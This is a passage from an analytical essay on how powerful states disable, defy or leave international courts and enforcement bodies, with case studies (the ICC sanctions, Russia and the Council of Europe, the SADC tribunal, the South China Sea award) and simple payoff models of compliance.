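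About 17,000 complaints against Russia were pending on that date, and the court went on deciding them. In July 2025 it also found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed 298 people in 2014. Russia has not complied. Under laws it passed in June 2022, its authorities ignore any judgment that took effect after 15 March 2022.

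Russia's departure hardly disrupted the court's work for the 46 remaining countries, and removed the source of about a quarter of its pending cases. But people in Russia lost a court that had often awarded them compensation, though it had seldom changed how the government behaved. The court has no jurisdiction over the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in an Arctic prison in February 2024, because he died 17 months after the cutoff for cases against Russia.

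### China and the South China Sea award

A state can also stay in a treaty but refuse to take part in a case. In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Members of the convention, including China, must arbitrate most disputes about it, but in 2006 China had used its right to exclude disputes over sea boundaries. China argued the case was really about boundaries and the ownership of islands, and it refused to appear or choose an arbitrator.

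The tribunal proceeded without China. Under the convention, the president of a separate court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, appointed the arbitrators whom the parties had not chosen. The Philippines paid China's share of the costs. The convention required the five arbitrators to check their jurisdiction and the merits of the Philippine claims rather than simply accept them. They treated China's published position paper as its argument on jurisdiction, and they declined to rule on some points.

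On 12 July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had violated Philippine rights by interfering with fishing and oil exploration. China called the award null and void and kept its ships in the disputed waters.

Refusing to appear probably hurt China's case, since nobody was there to question the Philippine witnesses. But China remained a party to the convention and kept all its rights under it, and leaving would not have ended a case that had already begun. China defied the tribunal but did not disable it, because the tribunal still worked and other states could still use the convention. The Philippines could not enforce the award, but it got an official finding that China had broken the law. President Duterte, who took office two weeks before the ruling,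 set it aside in the hope of Chinese investment. His successor has relied on the ruling again.

### When leaving does more harm than disabling

Leaving a court usually does less damage than disabling it when the remaining members have disputes of their own to settle. More states accept the World Court's optional clause now than when the United States left it in 1986, and they have gone on suing one another. By leaving, the United States also gave up its own right to sue under the clause. When it disabled the WTO's appeals process instead of leaving, every member lost access to binding appeals.

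The threat of leaving can still weaken a court that no state has left. Judges may go easier on a state they are afraid of losing, and this would not show up in a list of members. Departures can also add up. The ICC could lose Chad and Nauru and carry on much as before, but if the American campaign persuaded the wealthy members that pay most of its budget to leave, their exit would begin to disable it.

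The harm is greatest when a body exists mainly to restrain the member that leaves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it with one day left. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. International inspectors kept working in other countries, but North Korea no longer admitted them, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. Continuing jurisdiction over its earlier conduct would have helped little, because the danger lay in what it would do next.

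When an enforcement body has only two principal members, either can disable it by leaving. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a class of ground-launched missiles and set up a joint commission to handle complaints about cheating. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. In August 2019, after giving six months' notice, the United States left the treaty, and the commission had nothing left to supervise.

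## Pressure on judges, staff and budgets

The United States never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), so it cannot leave the court, vote against its budget or block the election of its judges. Since 2020 it has instead sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, and in October 2026 it extended the sanctions to the court itself. The ICC gets its judges and money from its members, but it also needs banks and software companies, many of which depend on the American market.

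### The quarrel over non-members' citizens

The ICC relied on its jurisdiction over crimes committed on members' territory to investigate American forces in Afghanistan and, in November 2024, to issue an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu. The State Department called such steps "illegitimate judicial overreach", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Sanctions ICC Judges, Prosecutors* (2025). Washington makes much the same charge against the WTO's Appellate Body.

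EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) sets out the usual reply, that any state may try a foreigner who commits a crime on its soil, so states may pool that power in a joint court. This is convincing for soldiers and ordinary officials but weaker for a serving president or prime minister. Other countries' courts generally cannot try a serving leader, and a state cannot hand over a power it does not have. The ICC's judges have held that this immunity does not apply before an international court, but states outside the ICC never agreed to that either.

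### From one prosecutor to half the bench

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president who has declared a national emergency freeze a foreigner's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with that person. Donald Trump first used it against the International Criminal Court in June 2020. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, put his order into effect through its *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2020). That September the government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and a senior colleague. President Biden revoked the order in April 2021.

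*Executive Order 14203* (Trump, 2025) declared a new emergency. The order covers any foreigner who directly engages in an ICC effort to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute an American, or a citizen of an American ally that is not a member of the court, without the consent of that person's country. Americans may not give a listed person money, goods or services. Listed people, their spouses and their children may not enter the United States.

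The government may also list anyone who gives a listed person material support, so the sanctions reach well beyond American territory. Baker McKenzie's *OFAC Publishes Regulations to Implement the Executive Order* explains that a foreign company can also be liable for causing an American one to break the ban. A European bank with business in New York therefore has good reason to drop a judge as a customer, even if no European law requires it to.

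| Date | Whom the United States listed | Total under the 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor | 1 |
| June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories | 6 |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 10 |
| September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | 13 |
| December 2025 | Two judges | 15 |
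| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a trial lawyer | 17 |
| October 2026 | The court itself | 18 |

Nine of the people listed are judges, half of the court's bench of 18. Some of the listings punished particular votes. On 15 December 2025, the judges Gocha Lordkipanidze and Erdenebalsuren Damdin voted with the majority to reject an Israeli appeal. Three days later the United States listed both, citing that vote, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump issues executive order sanctioning International Criminal Court (ICC)*. Lordkipanidze later argued for stopping the case against Rodrigo Duterte, so he does not always favor more power for the court. ICC judges publish their dissents, so a government can easily see whom to punish.

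### Bank accounts, software and travel

The sanctions affect the judges even in the Netherlands, where they live. The Express Tribune's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* notes that almost all banks operating internationally have close ties to the American financial system. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards and struggled to change currency and send money to relatives. An encyclopedia article, *Executive Order 14203*, quotes her calling these "small annoyances" that become paralysing when they come together. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, has said that an American travel company cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Khan lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, although Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

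Several senior officials left the court in the first months of the sanctions, and some aid groups stopped working with it. In 2025 the court prepared for worse by paying salaries months in advance, in case its banks cut it off, and by starting to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. It was still trying to reduce its dependence on American technology in September 2026, when Anderson interviewed the scholar Benjamin Thorne about the problem for *US sanctions* (2026).

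It is hard to say whether the sanctions slowed the court's cases. Public trials continued. The judges convicted a Sudanese militia leader in October 2025, and Duterte's trial opened on schedule in November 2026. Progress is harder to see in the cases that Washington objects to. In 2025 news organisations reported that prosecutors had held back requests for warrants against two Israeli ministers, partly because they feared further sanctions. But Khan had gone on leave that May during an inquiry into alleged sexual misconduct, which he denied, and his absence alone could have caused delays. The effect of the earlier sanctions is just as hard to assess. In September 2021 Khan dropped American forces from the priorities of the Afghan investigation, citing limited resources. The sanctions had ended five months before, and they may have influenced his decision as a warning or had no effect on it.

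American courts have given little help to the people on the sanctions list. In May 2026 a judge in Washington ordered the government to take Albanese off the list because her listing probably violated the right to free speech. An appeals court suspended the order nine days later, and the government put her back on. Three ICC judges sued in June, two of them over American bank accounts that the government had frozen. Human Rights Watch and three other groups also sued in August, a week before the government listed Akane and Seye (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026).

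### Sanctions on the court itself

On 9 October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced sanctions on the ICC as a whole, saying that if the court did not end its threats, "we will end the ICC". According to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’* (2026), the measures cut the court off from American financial services, technology companies and the dollar. They have not yet had their full effect. OFAC allowed six months to wind down dealings with the court, compared with about a month for the four court officials it listed in August 2025 (OFAC, 2025). OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) also announces four licences, covering certain dealings with the court, telecommunications and business software, staff pensions, and some of the court's detainees.

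The ICC's European members have a possible defence in the EU's blocking statute, a 1996 law that can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the European Commission to activate it for the court before the American licence expires. But when the EU used the statute in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, most large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared American penalties more than European ones. It might be safer to use a bank that serves only the court, and has no American business to lose, than to order ordinary banks to take the risk. *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has called the search for a way to maintain the court's payments "challenging".

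The sanctions had already disrupted the members' annual meeting. *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026) reports that members moved it from New York to The Hague, because American sanctions and visa rules would have kept out some participants, and shortened it from 11 days to eight. It opened on 30 November. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that the measures take effect on 7 April 2027, and that members expected to choose someone to lead talks with Washington but not to agree on reforms. Several diplomats said privately that members could clarify the court's power over serving leaders of non-member states, which would mean the United States had changed the rules of a court it never joined.

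Sanctions do not work this way for every large state. Russia is the only other country to have sanctioned Akane, according to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026). It also put ICC officials on a wanted list after the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023. Judges now have to avoid Russia and countries friendly to it, but few banks in The Hague depend on Russia. Military power adds little to a state's sanctions unless the state also controls something the court cannot easily buy elsewhere.

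### Unpaid dues at the United Nations

A member can put pressure on a body more simply by not paying its share of the budget. The United States is supposed to pay 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, which covers the Secretariat, human rights investigators and the World Court. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion to that budget, and the United States owed nearly all of it. By early February 2026, the American debt had grown to about $2.2 billion, including $767 million for 2026. The United States also owed money for peacekeeping. It paid about $160 million later that month.

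Secretary-General António Guterres warned in January that the UN could run out of cash by July. It was still operating in the autumn, but under a budget that had cut nearly a fifth of its posts. The shortage was made worse by a rule that required the UN to credit members with unspent money, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council set up an inquiry into atrocities in eastern Congo. A lack of funds then kept the inquiry from starting work for most of its first year, without anyone having to vote against it.

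Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. The rule does not apply in the Security Council, so a permanent member keeps its veto however much it owes. The threat has had some effect on the United States. In 1999, when the country was close to losing its Assembly vote, Congress agreed to pay much of an earlier debt on conditions that included a smaller American share of the UN budget. The other members cut that share from 25 to 22 per cent the next year. The United States kept its vote, and by withholding money it had permanently lowered its share.

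### Russia and the Council of Europe

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' right to vote. From June 2017 Russia refused to pay its dues, about €33 million a year or 7 per cent of the Council's budget, until the assembly restored their rights. The assembly also elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights, and Russian politicians argued that Russia need not obey judges its delegates had no part in choosing.

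In June 2019 the assembly voted by 118 to 62 to give up its power to suspend delegates' voting rights when it reviews their credentials. The Russians returned with full rights, although Russia had not left Crimea. Ukraine's delegation walked out, and Russia resumed payment. Money was only part of the pressure. Russia had also hinted that it might leave the Council, and many who voted for the compromise wanted to keep the court open to Russian citizens. The court had kept ruling against Russia throughout the dispute, so Russia regained its seats but did not get more favourable rulings. Russia lost the seats again in February 2022, when the Council suspended it for invading Ukraine.

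### The Southern African tribunal

Zimbabwe helped close a court when its economy had collapsed. From 2000 its government seized thousands of farms, most from white owners, and in 2005 it changed the constitution to stop its courts from hearing challenges to the seizures. Mike Campbell, a farmer, took his case to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a group of states, and 77 others joined him. On 28 November 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to a court and discriminated against them by race, and that it owed them fair compensation.

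Zimbabwe refused to comply and argued that the tribunal had no legal authority because too few members had ratified its protocol. The tribunal reported the refusal to the region's leaders, who were supposed to decide how to respond. In August 2010 they instead ordered a review of the tribunal and told it to take no new cases in the meantime. The reviewers concluded that the tribunal was lawful, but in May 2011 the leaders decided not to reappoint the judges whose terms had ended the previous August or to replace those whose terms would end that October. In 2014 they signed a new protocol that would let only states bring cases. Almost all the old cases had come from individuals and companies, so the tribunal would have had little to do under the new rules. A decade later the protocol still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

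SADC's leaders decide by consensus, so Zimbabwe could probably have kept seats on the tribunal empty by itself, as the United States does at the WTO. But it needed the other members to suspend the tribunal or rewrite its protocol. They may have agreed partly out of loyalty to Zimbabwe's president, Robert Mugabe, whom many of them admired for his part in ending white rule. But they could have shown that loyalty just by ignoring the Campbell ruling. Instead they took away access for all citizens, including their own, which suggests that they also feared rulings against themselves. Tanzania's president, Jakaya Kikwete, reportedly warned his colleagues that they had created a monster that would devour them all. A weak state can therefore disable a court if enough other members would also prefer not to face it.

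### Cost, speed and reversibility

| Case | Cost to the state | Time it took | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions on the ICC | Friction with allies and lost sales for American companies | A day to list a judge; six months' notice for the court | A decision by the president |
| US arrears at the UN | None at first; eventually its vote in the Assembly | Years | Payment |
| Russia's unpaid dues | A debt it later had to pay, and the risk of suspension | Two years | Payment, though the assembly's rule change would remain |
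| Zimbabwe and the SADC tribunal | Very little | 21 months from the ruling to the suspension | Agreement among the region's leaders on new judges |

A president can impose sanctions quickly and, in principle, lift them quickly. The emergency declaration behind them lapses unless the president renews it each year, as Trump (2026) did in January. But the court had only four years between Biden's reversal in 2021 and the next order, so replacing its American software will be worth finishing even if the next president lifts the sanctions. An AI arbiter's operators would have the same reason to worry about their suppliers.

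South Africa, the weakest of the three states, took part in the most lasting damage. The UN's staff and the ICC's judges are still in place and could resume normal work if they regained funding or access to banks, but the Southern African tribunal has no judges left. In December 2018 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully in helping to suspend the tribunal, and the following year his successor withdrew South Africa's signature from the 2014 protocol. The tribunal stayed closed because one government could not appoint new judges on its own.

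## When a powerful member puts up with adverse rulings

On 10 November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American tariffs on imported steel. President George W. Bush ended the tariffs less than a month later, as the EU threatened to retaliate. By 2017 the United States was blocking appointments to the Appellate Body's empty seats. A rough calculation of what a member gains and loses by obeying can explain both decisions.

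### An illustrative model

The illustrative model below uses invented numbers. It describes a member that has just lost a case and can either comply with the ruling or disable the body.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | What a working body is worth to the member in each period | 3 or 2.5 |
| c | The cost of complying with an adverse ruling | 10 |
| p | The chance of an adverse ruling in any later period | 0.2 |
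| d | The discount factor: what a gain of 1 next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| k | The one-off cost of disabling the body, such as friction with allies | 2 |

A member that complies pays c now and expects to gain b − pc in every later period. A gain of 1 in every later period is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on today, which adds up to d/(1 − d), or 9. A member that disables the body pays k, escapes the ruling and gets nothing from the body afterwards. Complying is therefore at least as good as disabling if:

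−c + [d/(1 − d)] × (b − pc) ≥ −k

If the body is worth 3 per period to the member, the member expects to gain 3 − 2 = 1 in each later period. Complying is then worth −10 + 9 = −1, which is better than the −2 from disabling the body. If the body is worth only 2.5, complying is worth −10 + 4.5 = −5.5, and the member disables it. The threshold is about 2.89, so a member that starts at 3 can switch from complying to disabling when the body's value to it falls by less than 4 per cent, even if the rulings get no worse.

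Posner and Yoo similarly argue that a state complies when the burden of complying is smaller than the future benefits of using tribunals. They have in mind a state that would lose its own credibility as a litigant if it didn't comply, so their condition doesn't separately count what the state would lose by closing the tribunal to everyone.

### When defiance is cheap

The member may also defy the ruling and leave the body in place. Suppose retaliation or a worse reputation lowers its payoff by 4 each time it does this. If the body is worth 2.5 to the member, defying is worth −4 + 9 × (2.5 − 0.8) = 11.3, far more than disabling the body. The body survives because the member can ignore its rulings and so has little reason to disable it.

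But a member that values the body at 3 will now defy it too, because defying is worth 15.8 to it and complying only −1. As long as defiance costs less than compliance and does the body no harm, no member in this position ever complies. Raising the cost of defiance affects the two members differently:

| Cost of defying one ruling | Member that values the body at 2.5 | Member that values the body at 3 |
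|---|---|---|
| 4 | Defies | Defies |
| 9 | Disables | Defies |
| 11 | Disables | Complies |

Tougher penalties make the more interested member obey but lead the less interested one to disable the body. Pahis explains the American blockade by arguing that Washington expected open defiance to do it more harm than destroying the court would. That explanation fits the lower two rows of the middle column.

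How much a powerful member risks by defying a ruling also depends on who won the case. Posner and Yoo cite a study by the economist Chad Bown of trade disputes between 1973 and 1998. Bown found that a case was more likely to increase trade if the complaining country bought a large share of the losing country's exports, and so could hurt it by retaliating. The change from GATT to the WTO made no detectable difference. A powerful member may therefore risk much less by defying a small country than by defying the EU, even though the rules are the same.

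When a powerful member loses little by defying rulings, the body survives, but the promise it was meant to secure is weaker. If everyone knows that the member loses 4 by defying a ruling, other members can count on it to obey only when it would lose less than 4 by obeying. They will therefore make fewer concessions in return for its promise.

### Does a defied body keep its value?

The figure of 11.3 assumes that the body is worth as much after the member defies it as before. That is generous, since other members may copy the defiance or stop bringing cases. Even so, a member for whom the body is initially worth 2.5 per period would still rather defy it than disable it, as long as one act of defiance left it worth at least 1.02 per period and later acts did no further damage.

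Repeated damage is more dangerous. Suppose each defied ruling removes a quarter of the body's remaining value. After the member defies three adverse rulings, the value has fallen from 2.5 to about 1.05. Defying a fourth would reduce it to 0.79, too little to justify losing another 4. The member therefore disables the body instead, an outcome that easy defiance has delayed but not prevented.

A fragile body can also make a member more likely to comply. If one act of defiance would permanently cut the body's value to a member from 3 to less than about 1.13, that member does better by complying. Helfer and Slaughter's warning about loud defiance early in a tribunal's life suggests that new courts may be this fragile. Fragility deters defiance only by members that want to keep the court.

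Real courts have survived a lot of disobedience. By Posner and Yoo's count, states fully complied with only 4 per cent of the judgments of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in the data available in 2005, though they paid full compensation in nearly a quarter of cases. The court stayed open, but it had received only 32 cases by 2000. GATT lasted for decades even though losing governments could block rulings, but in some years no government used its dispute system. A body's survival is therefore weak evidence that it keeps its full value when states defy it.

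### Should judges depend on the states before them?

Posner and Yoo disagree with Helfer and Slaughter partly about which number in the model an independent judge changes. Posner and Yoo expect independent judges to produce more rulings that a losing state cannot accept, which raises p or c. Helfer and Slaughter expect such judges to make everyone's promises more believable, which raises b. With the other numbers as above, if p rises from 0.2 to 0.3, b must rise by 1 to keep the member complying. Either side could be right about a particular court.

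Posner and Yoo used data to test whether independence makes international tribunals more effective. They gave each tribunal one point for each of five signs of independence: compulsory jurisdiction, a permanent bench, fixed terms, letting other states join a case, and not guaranteeing each party a judge of its own nationality. GATT panels scored zero and the Appellate Body scored five. Posner and Yoo then compared how often states used each tribunal and obeyed it, and concluded that independence did not help and might do harm.

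Posner and Yoo's best comparison is between GATT and the WTO, because both dealt with trade. Members filed 9.2 complaints a year under GATT and 34.7 under the WTO up to 2003. But the WTO had more members, and when Posner and Yoo counted only GATT's last six years and divided complaints by the number of possible pairs of members, the two rates were almost the same. This adjustment is somewhat unfair to the WTO, since many of the added pairs were small countries that hardly traded with each other. Complaints per member rose by about 40 per cent. Governments that clearly lost complied fully in 54 per cent of GATT cases from 1980 to 1994, and in 73 per cent of WTO cases from 1995 to 2000. With only 109 cases in all, the difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the WTO was better, but it does not support the view that it was worse either.

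Helfer and Slaughter point out that the three tribunals with the best scores on both independence and effectiveness were the WTO's Appellate Body and Europe's two main courts. Posner and Yoo exclude the European courts because they serve an unusually integrated group of countries, and they discount the WTO. Their reason for excluding the European courts is sensible, but it leaves few independent courts for testing their theory.

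Posner and Yoo's preferred example of a dependent tribunal is the one that Iran and the United States set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis. Each government chose three judges, and those six chose three more. The tribunal resolved nearly all of about 3,900 claims and awarded Americans more than $2 billion. But the agreement had placed some of Iran's frozen assets in a foreign bank account, and the bank paid successful American claims from it. Iran had little opportunity to defy those awards, so the account may explain its compliance better than the way the judges were chosen.

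Helfer and Slaughter concede that dependent tribunals may do as well as independent ones when only two states are involved, because each can retaliate directly against the other. When there are many members, one state's breach hurts all of them, and retaliation aimed at the offender is harder to organise. Dependent judges also have little reason to protect anyone outside the case. Their example is two countries that share a stock of migratory fish. A tribunal that needs to please both might let them catch too many, leaving fewer for every other country that fishes the stock.

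The Appellate Body's fate partly supports both sides. Posner and Yoo's early draft, *A Theory of International Adjudication*, made a pessimistic prediction about WTO dispute settlement that the published abstract left out. That prediction now looks right, although the Appellate Body worked for more than two decades. Helfer and Slaughter correctly expected members to stay in the WTO, because leaving would mean giving up the whole package of trade rules. But they also thought that states' controls over judges were safe partly because many of them were difficult or costly to use, and refusing consensus on an appointment was neither. In the model, a member that values the body at 2.5 does not comply when disabling it costs 2. It would comply if disabling cost at least 5.5 and defiance cost at least as much as compliance.

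Helfer and Slaughter also quote the legal scholar Richard Steinberg's warning that judge-made law would provoke a political reaction if it made a powerful member consistently lose both the cases it brought and those brought against it. Steinberg had found little sign of this in the WTO's first eight years. The United States turned against the court even though it went on winning most of the cases it brought. Apparently, a government can turn hostile without losing both kinds of case if it cares more about the laws it has to change than about the foreign markets it opens.

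In a later online debate, Helfer argued that existing controls on courts were sufficient and noted that more and more states were accepting their jurisdiction. Opinio Juris' *Competition and Control* (2008) replied that courts can clarify the law only if states have effective controls over them. The number of states that accept a court is a poor guide to how long its most powerful member will put up with it.

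### Reappointment and published votes

Drawing on interviews with current and former judges, Dunoff and Pollack (2017) argue in *Judicial Trilemma* that a court can fully achieve only two of independence, accountability and transparency. Independence means that judges can decide cases on the facts and the law. Accountability comes mainly from judges having to seek reappointment or re-election. Transparency lets outsiders see how each judge voted, for example through signed dissents.

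Governments can punish judges for their votes if they can see those votes and refuse the judges another term. To keep its judges independent, a court therefore has to hide their votes or give them a single term. Helfer and Slaughter describe a 2004 protocol that replaced renewable six-year terms at the European Court of Human Rights with single nine-year terms. Its drafters said they wanted to strengthen the judges' independence.

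The Appellate Body's judges served renewable terms and kept their individual opinions anonymous. Anonymity did not protect Seung Wha Chang, because everyone knew which three judges had heard each case. The Obama administration blocked his reappointment, holding him responsible for rulings he had made jointly with other judges. The International Criminal Court gives its judges a single term and publishes their votes, and the United States has sanctioned some of them for how they voted. A single term protects judges from member states' power over reappointment, but not from other kinds of pressure.

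Some accountability to powerful members may help a court survive. A powerful member that can influence who the judges are may expect fewer or milder defeats and have less reason to disable the court. The Obama administration used its power over appointments to influence who served, but the Trump administration later used the same power to leave every seat empty.

### Paying to escape an obligation

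Many agreements let a government suspend an obligation if it accepts a penalty, so it does not have to choose between full obedience and open defiance. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study these escape clauses in a model of two governments. In each period, each government faces unpredictable political pressure to protect its industries. It can keep its promise, abandon the agreement, or raise a trade barrier for one period, accept a penalty and then return to cooperation. The other government tolerates the escape because it may want to do the same one day.

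Without an escape clause, the agreement in Rosendorff and Milner's model survives only if the greatest possible temptation to cheat is smaller than the value of future cooperation. An escape clause allows it to survive any shock, as long as the penalty for using the clause is low enough that governments would rather accept it than leave. If the penalty is too low, however, governments will use the clause constantly and the agreement will achieve little.

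The same logic can apply to rulings. Suppose the member that values the body at 2.5 faces adverse rulings of two kinds, half costing 4 to obey and half costing 16, so the average is still 10. The member may pay a fixed price instead of obeying, and the body keeps its value because the payment compensates the winner.

| Price of not obeying | Rulings that cost 4 | Rulings that cost 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
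| Below 4 | Pays | Pays | The body survives but the member never obeys |
| Between 4 and 11 | Obeys | Pays | The body survives and half its rulings bind |
| Above 11 | Obeys | Disables | The body ends at the first expensive ruling |

A well-chosen penalty for defying rulings is better than a very small one because the member still obeys the easier rulings and the winner gets something when the member disobeys. It also reduces the need to find out whether a government is telling the truth about its political troubles, since a government that exaggerates them still faces the penalty. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) starts from the problem that only the government itself knows how much pressure it is under.

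The practical problem is setting the penalty. Rosendorff and Milner assume two identical countries, which can easily agree on a penalty, but they acknowledge that countries that differ would want different ones. Experience under GATT suggests that governments do respond to penalties. They used the main safeguard clause, which required compensation or exposed them to retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping measures, which carried neither consequence, more than 2,000 times from 1970 to about the end of the century.

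WTO negotiators tried to make safeguards more attractive by barring retaliation during a safeguard's first three years. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, the Appellate Body's strict rulings then made safeguards too hard to use again, which supports Goldstein and Sykes's complaint about rigid rules.

Arms control treaties seldom have escape clauses, though many let a party withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because governments face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another likely reason is that a temporary breach can do permanent harm. If a country removes a tariff after three years, its trading partners will have lost some sales. If it spends those years building forbidden missiles, paying a penalty will not make its neighbours safe again.

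### When power is shifting

So far the value of the body has been constant in the model, but a member may expect it to fall. Suppose the body is worth 3 today, but the member knows it will be worth only 2.5 from the next period on. The member's best alternative to disabling the body now is to comply this time and disable it at the next adverse ruling. That plan is worth −3.25, so the member disables the body now, even though it would comply if it expected the value to stay at 3.

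The political scientist Robert Powell made a more general argument about power in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A rising state may sincerely offer its rival a good settlement today, but it cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the declining state may prefer to fight immediately, although both would be better off with a lasting peaceful deal.

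A simplified example shows why. Two states share an income of 1 a year, worth 10 today at a discount factor of 0.9. War would destroy a fifth of it and give the remaining 8 to the winner. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning now but will have only a 30 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 5.6 to it. If it waits, the rising state will be able to get 5.6 by fighting next year and will not accept less, which leaves the declining state at most 4.4. Even if the declining state receives all of this year's income, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96 to it, so it fights. If its chance of winning would fall only to 50 per cent, peace could be worth up to 6.4, and the two could settle.

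A shared court could solve this problem by holding the rising state to today's terms, but only if it would still bind that state in ten or twenty years. The declining state has to judge whether it would, since the rising state could disable the court later, perhaps more easily than it can now. If either state can easily close the court, it gives the declining state little security.

This partly supports the realist explanation of American policy. But a declining state may also value a court more, because it can no longer get what it wants by bargaining alone. That may be why the EU, which has also lost ground to China, still wants the Appellate Body, while the United States prefers to use its large market to extract concessions from countries one at a time.

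## Rules that keep a body working when one member objects

The judges of the WTO's Appellate Body had to leave when their terms ended, even if nobody had replaced them. Under Article 13(3) of the United Nations' *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, by contrast, that court's judges "continue to discharge their duties until their places have been filled". This rule, called a holdover, is one of several that can keep an enforcement body working when a powerful member objects. Each rule protects only some of what a body needs, and a state blocked by one rule usually looks for another way to object.

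### Judges who stay until someone replaces them

Holdover keeps judges in office when no successors are elected, but it cannot bring a court cases. Its hardest test came at the World Court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, which had the same rule. The judges' terms ended in December 1939, and the League of Nations held no election because of the war. The judges stayed in office until January 1946, when they resigned to make way for the World Court. They did almost no judicial work in those years because governments had stopped bringing cases and Germany had occupied The Hague.

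The European Court of Human Rights uses the rule in more ordinary circumstances. The term of its Ukrainian judge, Ganna Yudkivska, ended in 2019, but choosing a successor took until 2022, and she kept hearing cases in the meantime.

The WTO treaty has no rule that keeps judges in office until members replace them. The Appellate Body's own procedures let departing judges finish appeals they had begun, as World Court judges also do, but not take new ones. If the treaty had kept judges in office, six of the seven seats would still have been full after the blockade began. Only Hyun Chong Kim's would have been empty, because he resigned. An appeal needs three judges, so the United States would have had to wait for four of the other six to die or resign before its blockade stopped appeals.

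Holdover also changes what a government gains by blocking. The Obama administration removed Seung Wha Chang by refusing him a second term. Under holdover, Chang would have stayed until a successor arrived, so Washington would have had a reason to agree on one quickly. But a government that liked the existing judges could have kept them for years by blocking every successor. Judges who stay that long also become easier to attack. American officials complained even about judges who stayed only to finish old appeals. Holdover is therefore safest when it lasts only until an election that no single member can stop.

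### Elections that one state cannot stop

The General Assembly and the Security Council elect the World Court's judges by secret ballot. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which means 97 votes in the Assembly and eight in the Council, where the veto does not apply (Center on International Cooperation's *Electing ICJ Judges* (2026)). On 3 November 2026, nine candidates competed for five seats. EJIL: Talk!'s *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026) gives the first-round votes.

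| Candidate | Assembly (97 needed) | Council (8 needed) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rena Lee, Singapore | 151 | 13 | Won in the first round |
| François Alabrune, France | 146 | 13 | Won in the first round |
| Dapo Akande, United Kingdom | 129 | 11 | Won in the first round |
| Mahmoud Hmoud, Jordan | 106 | 10 | Won in the first round |
| Phoebe Okowa, Kenya | 117 | 6 | Won in the third round |
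| Jin-Hyun Paik, South Korea | 92 | 7 | Lost |
| Charles Jalloh, Sierra Leone | 82 | 5 | Lost |
| Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez, Ecuador | 73 | 9 | Lost |
| Luz Ibáñez Carranza, Peru | 5 | 0 | Lost |

The Assembly and the Council disagreed about the fifth seat. Okowa had a majority in the Assembly but was two votes short in the Council, while Vázquez-Bermúdez had a majority in the Council but not in the Assembly. Xinhua's *5 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice* (2026) reports that both organs needed three rounds to reach a conclusive result. If the two organs keep disagreeing, Article 12 of the Centre for International Law's *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945) lets either one request a conference of six members, three from each, to propose a name. If that fails, the judges already elected fill the seat from among the candidates who received votes, and the eldest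 judge breaks a tie.

Britain came close to asking for that conference in 2017, when its judge, Christopher Greenwood, was running against India's Dalveer Bhandari for the last seat. The Council favoured Greenwood, but the Assembly favoured Bhandari by a wide margin. Britain eventually withdrew Greenwood's candidacy, which left it without a judge on the Court for the first time. It stayed under the Court's jurisdiction, nominated Akande for the next suitable election and got its seat back. Russia lost its judge in 2023 and still has none, and the Court continues to work.

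Britain's behaviour is encouraging, but Britain did not face a hard test because it had lost only an election. The United States has had a judge on the Court for almost all of the Court's history and still withdrew its consent to be sued there.

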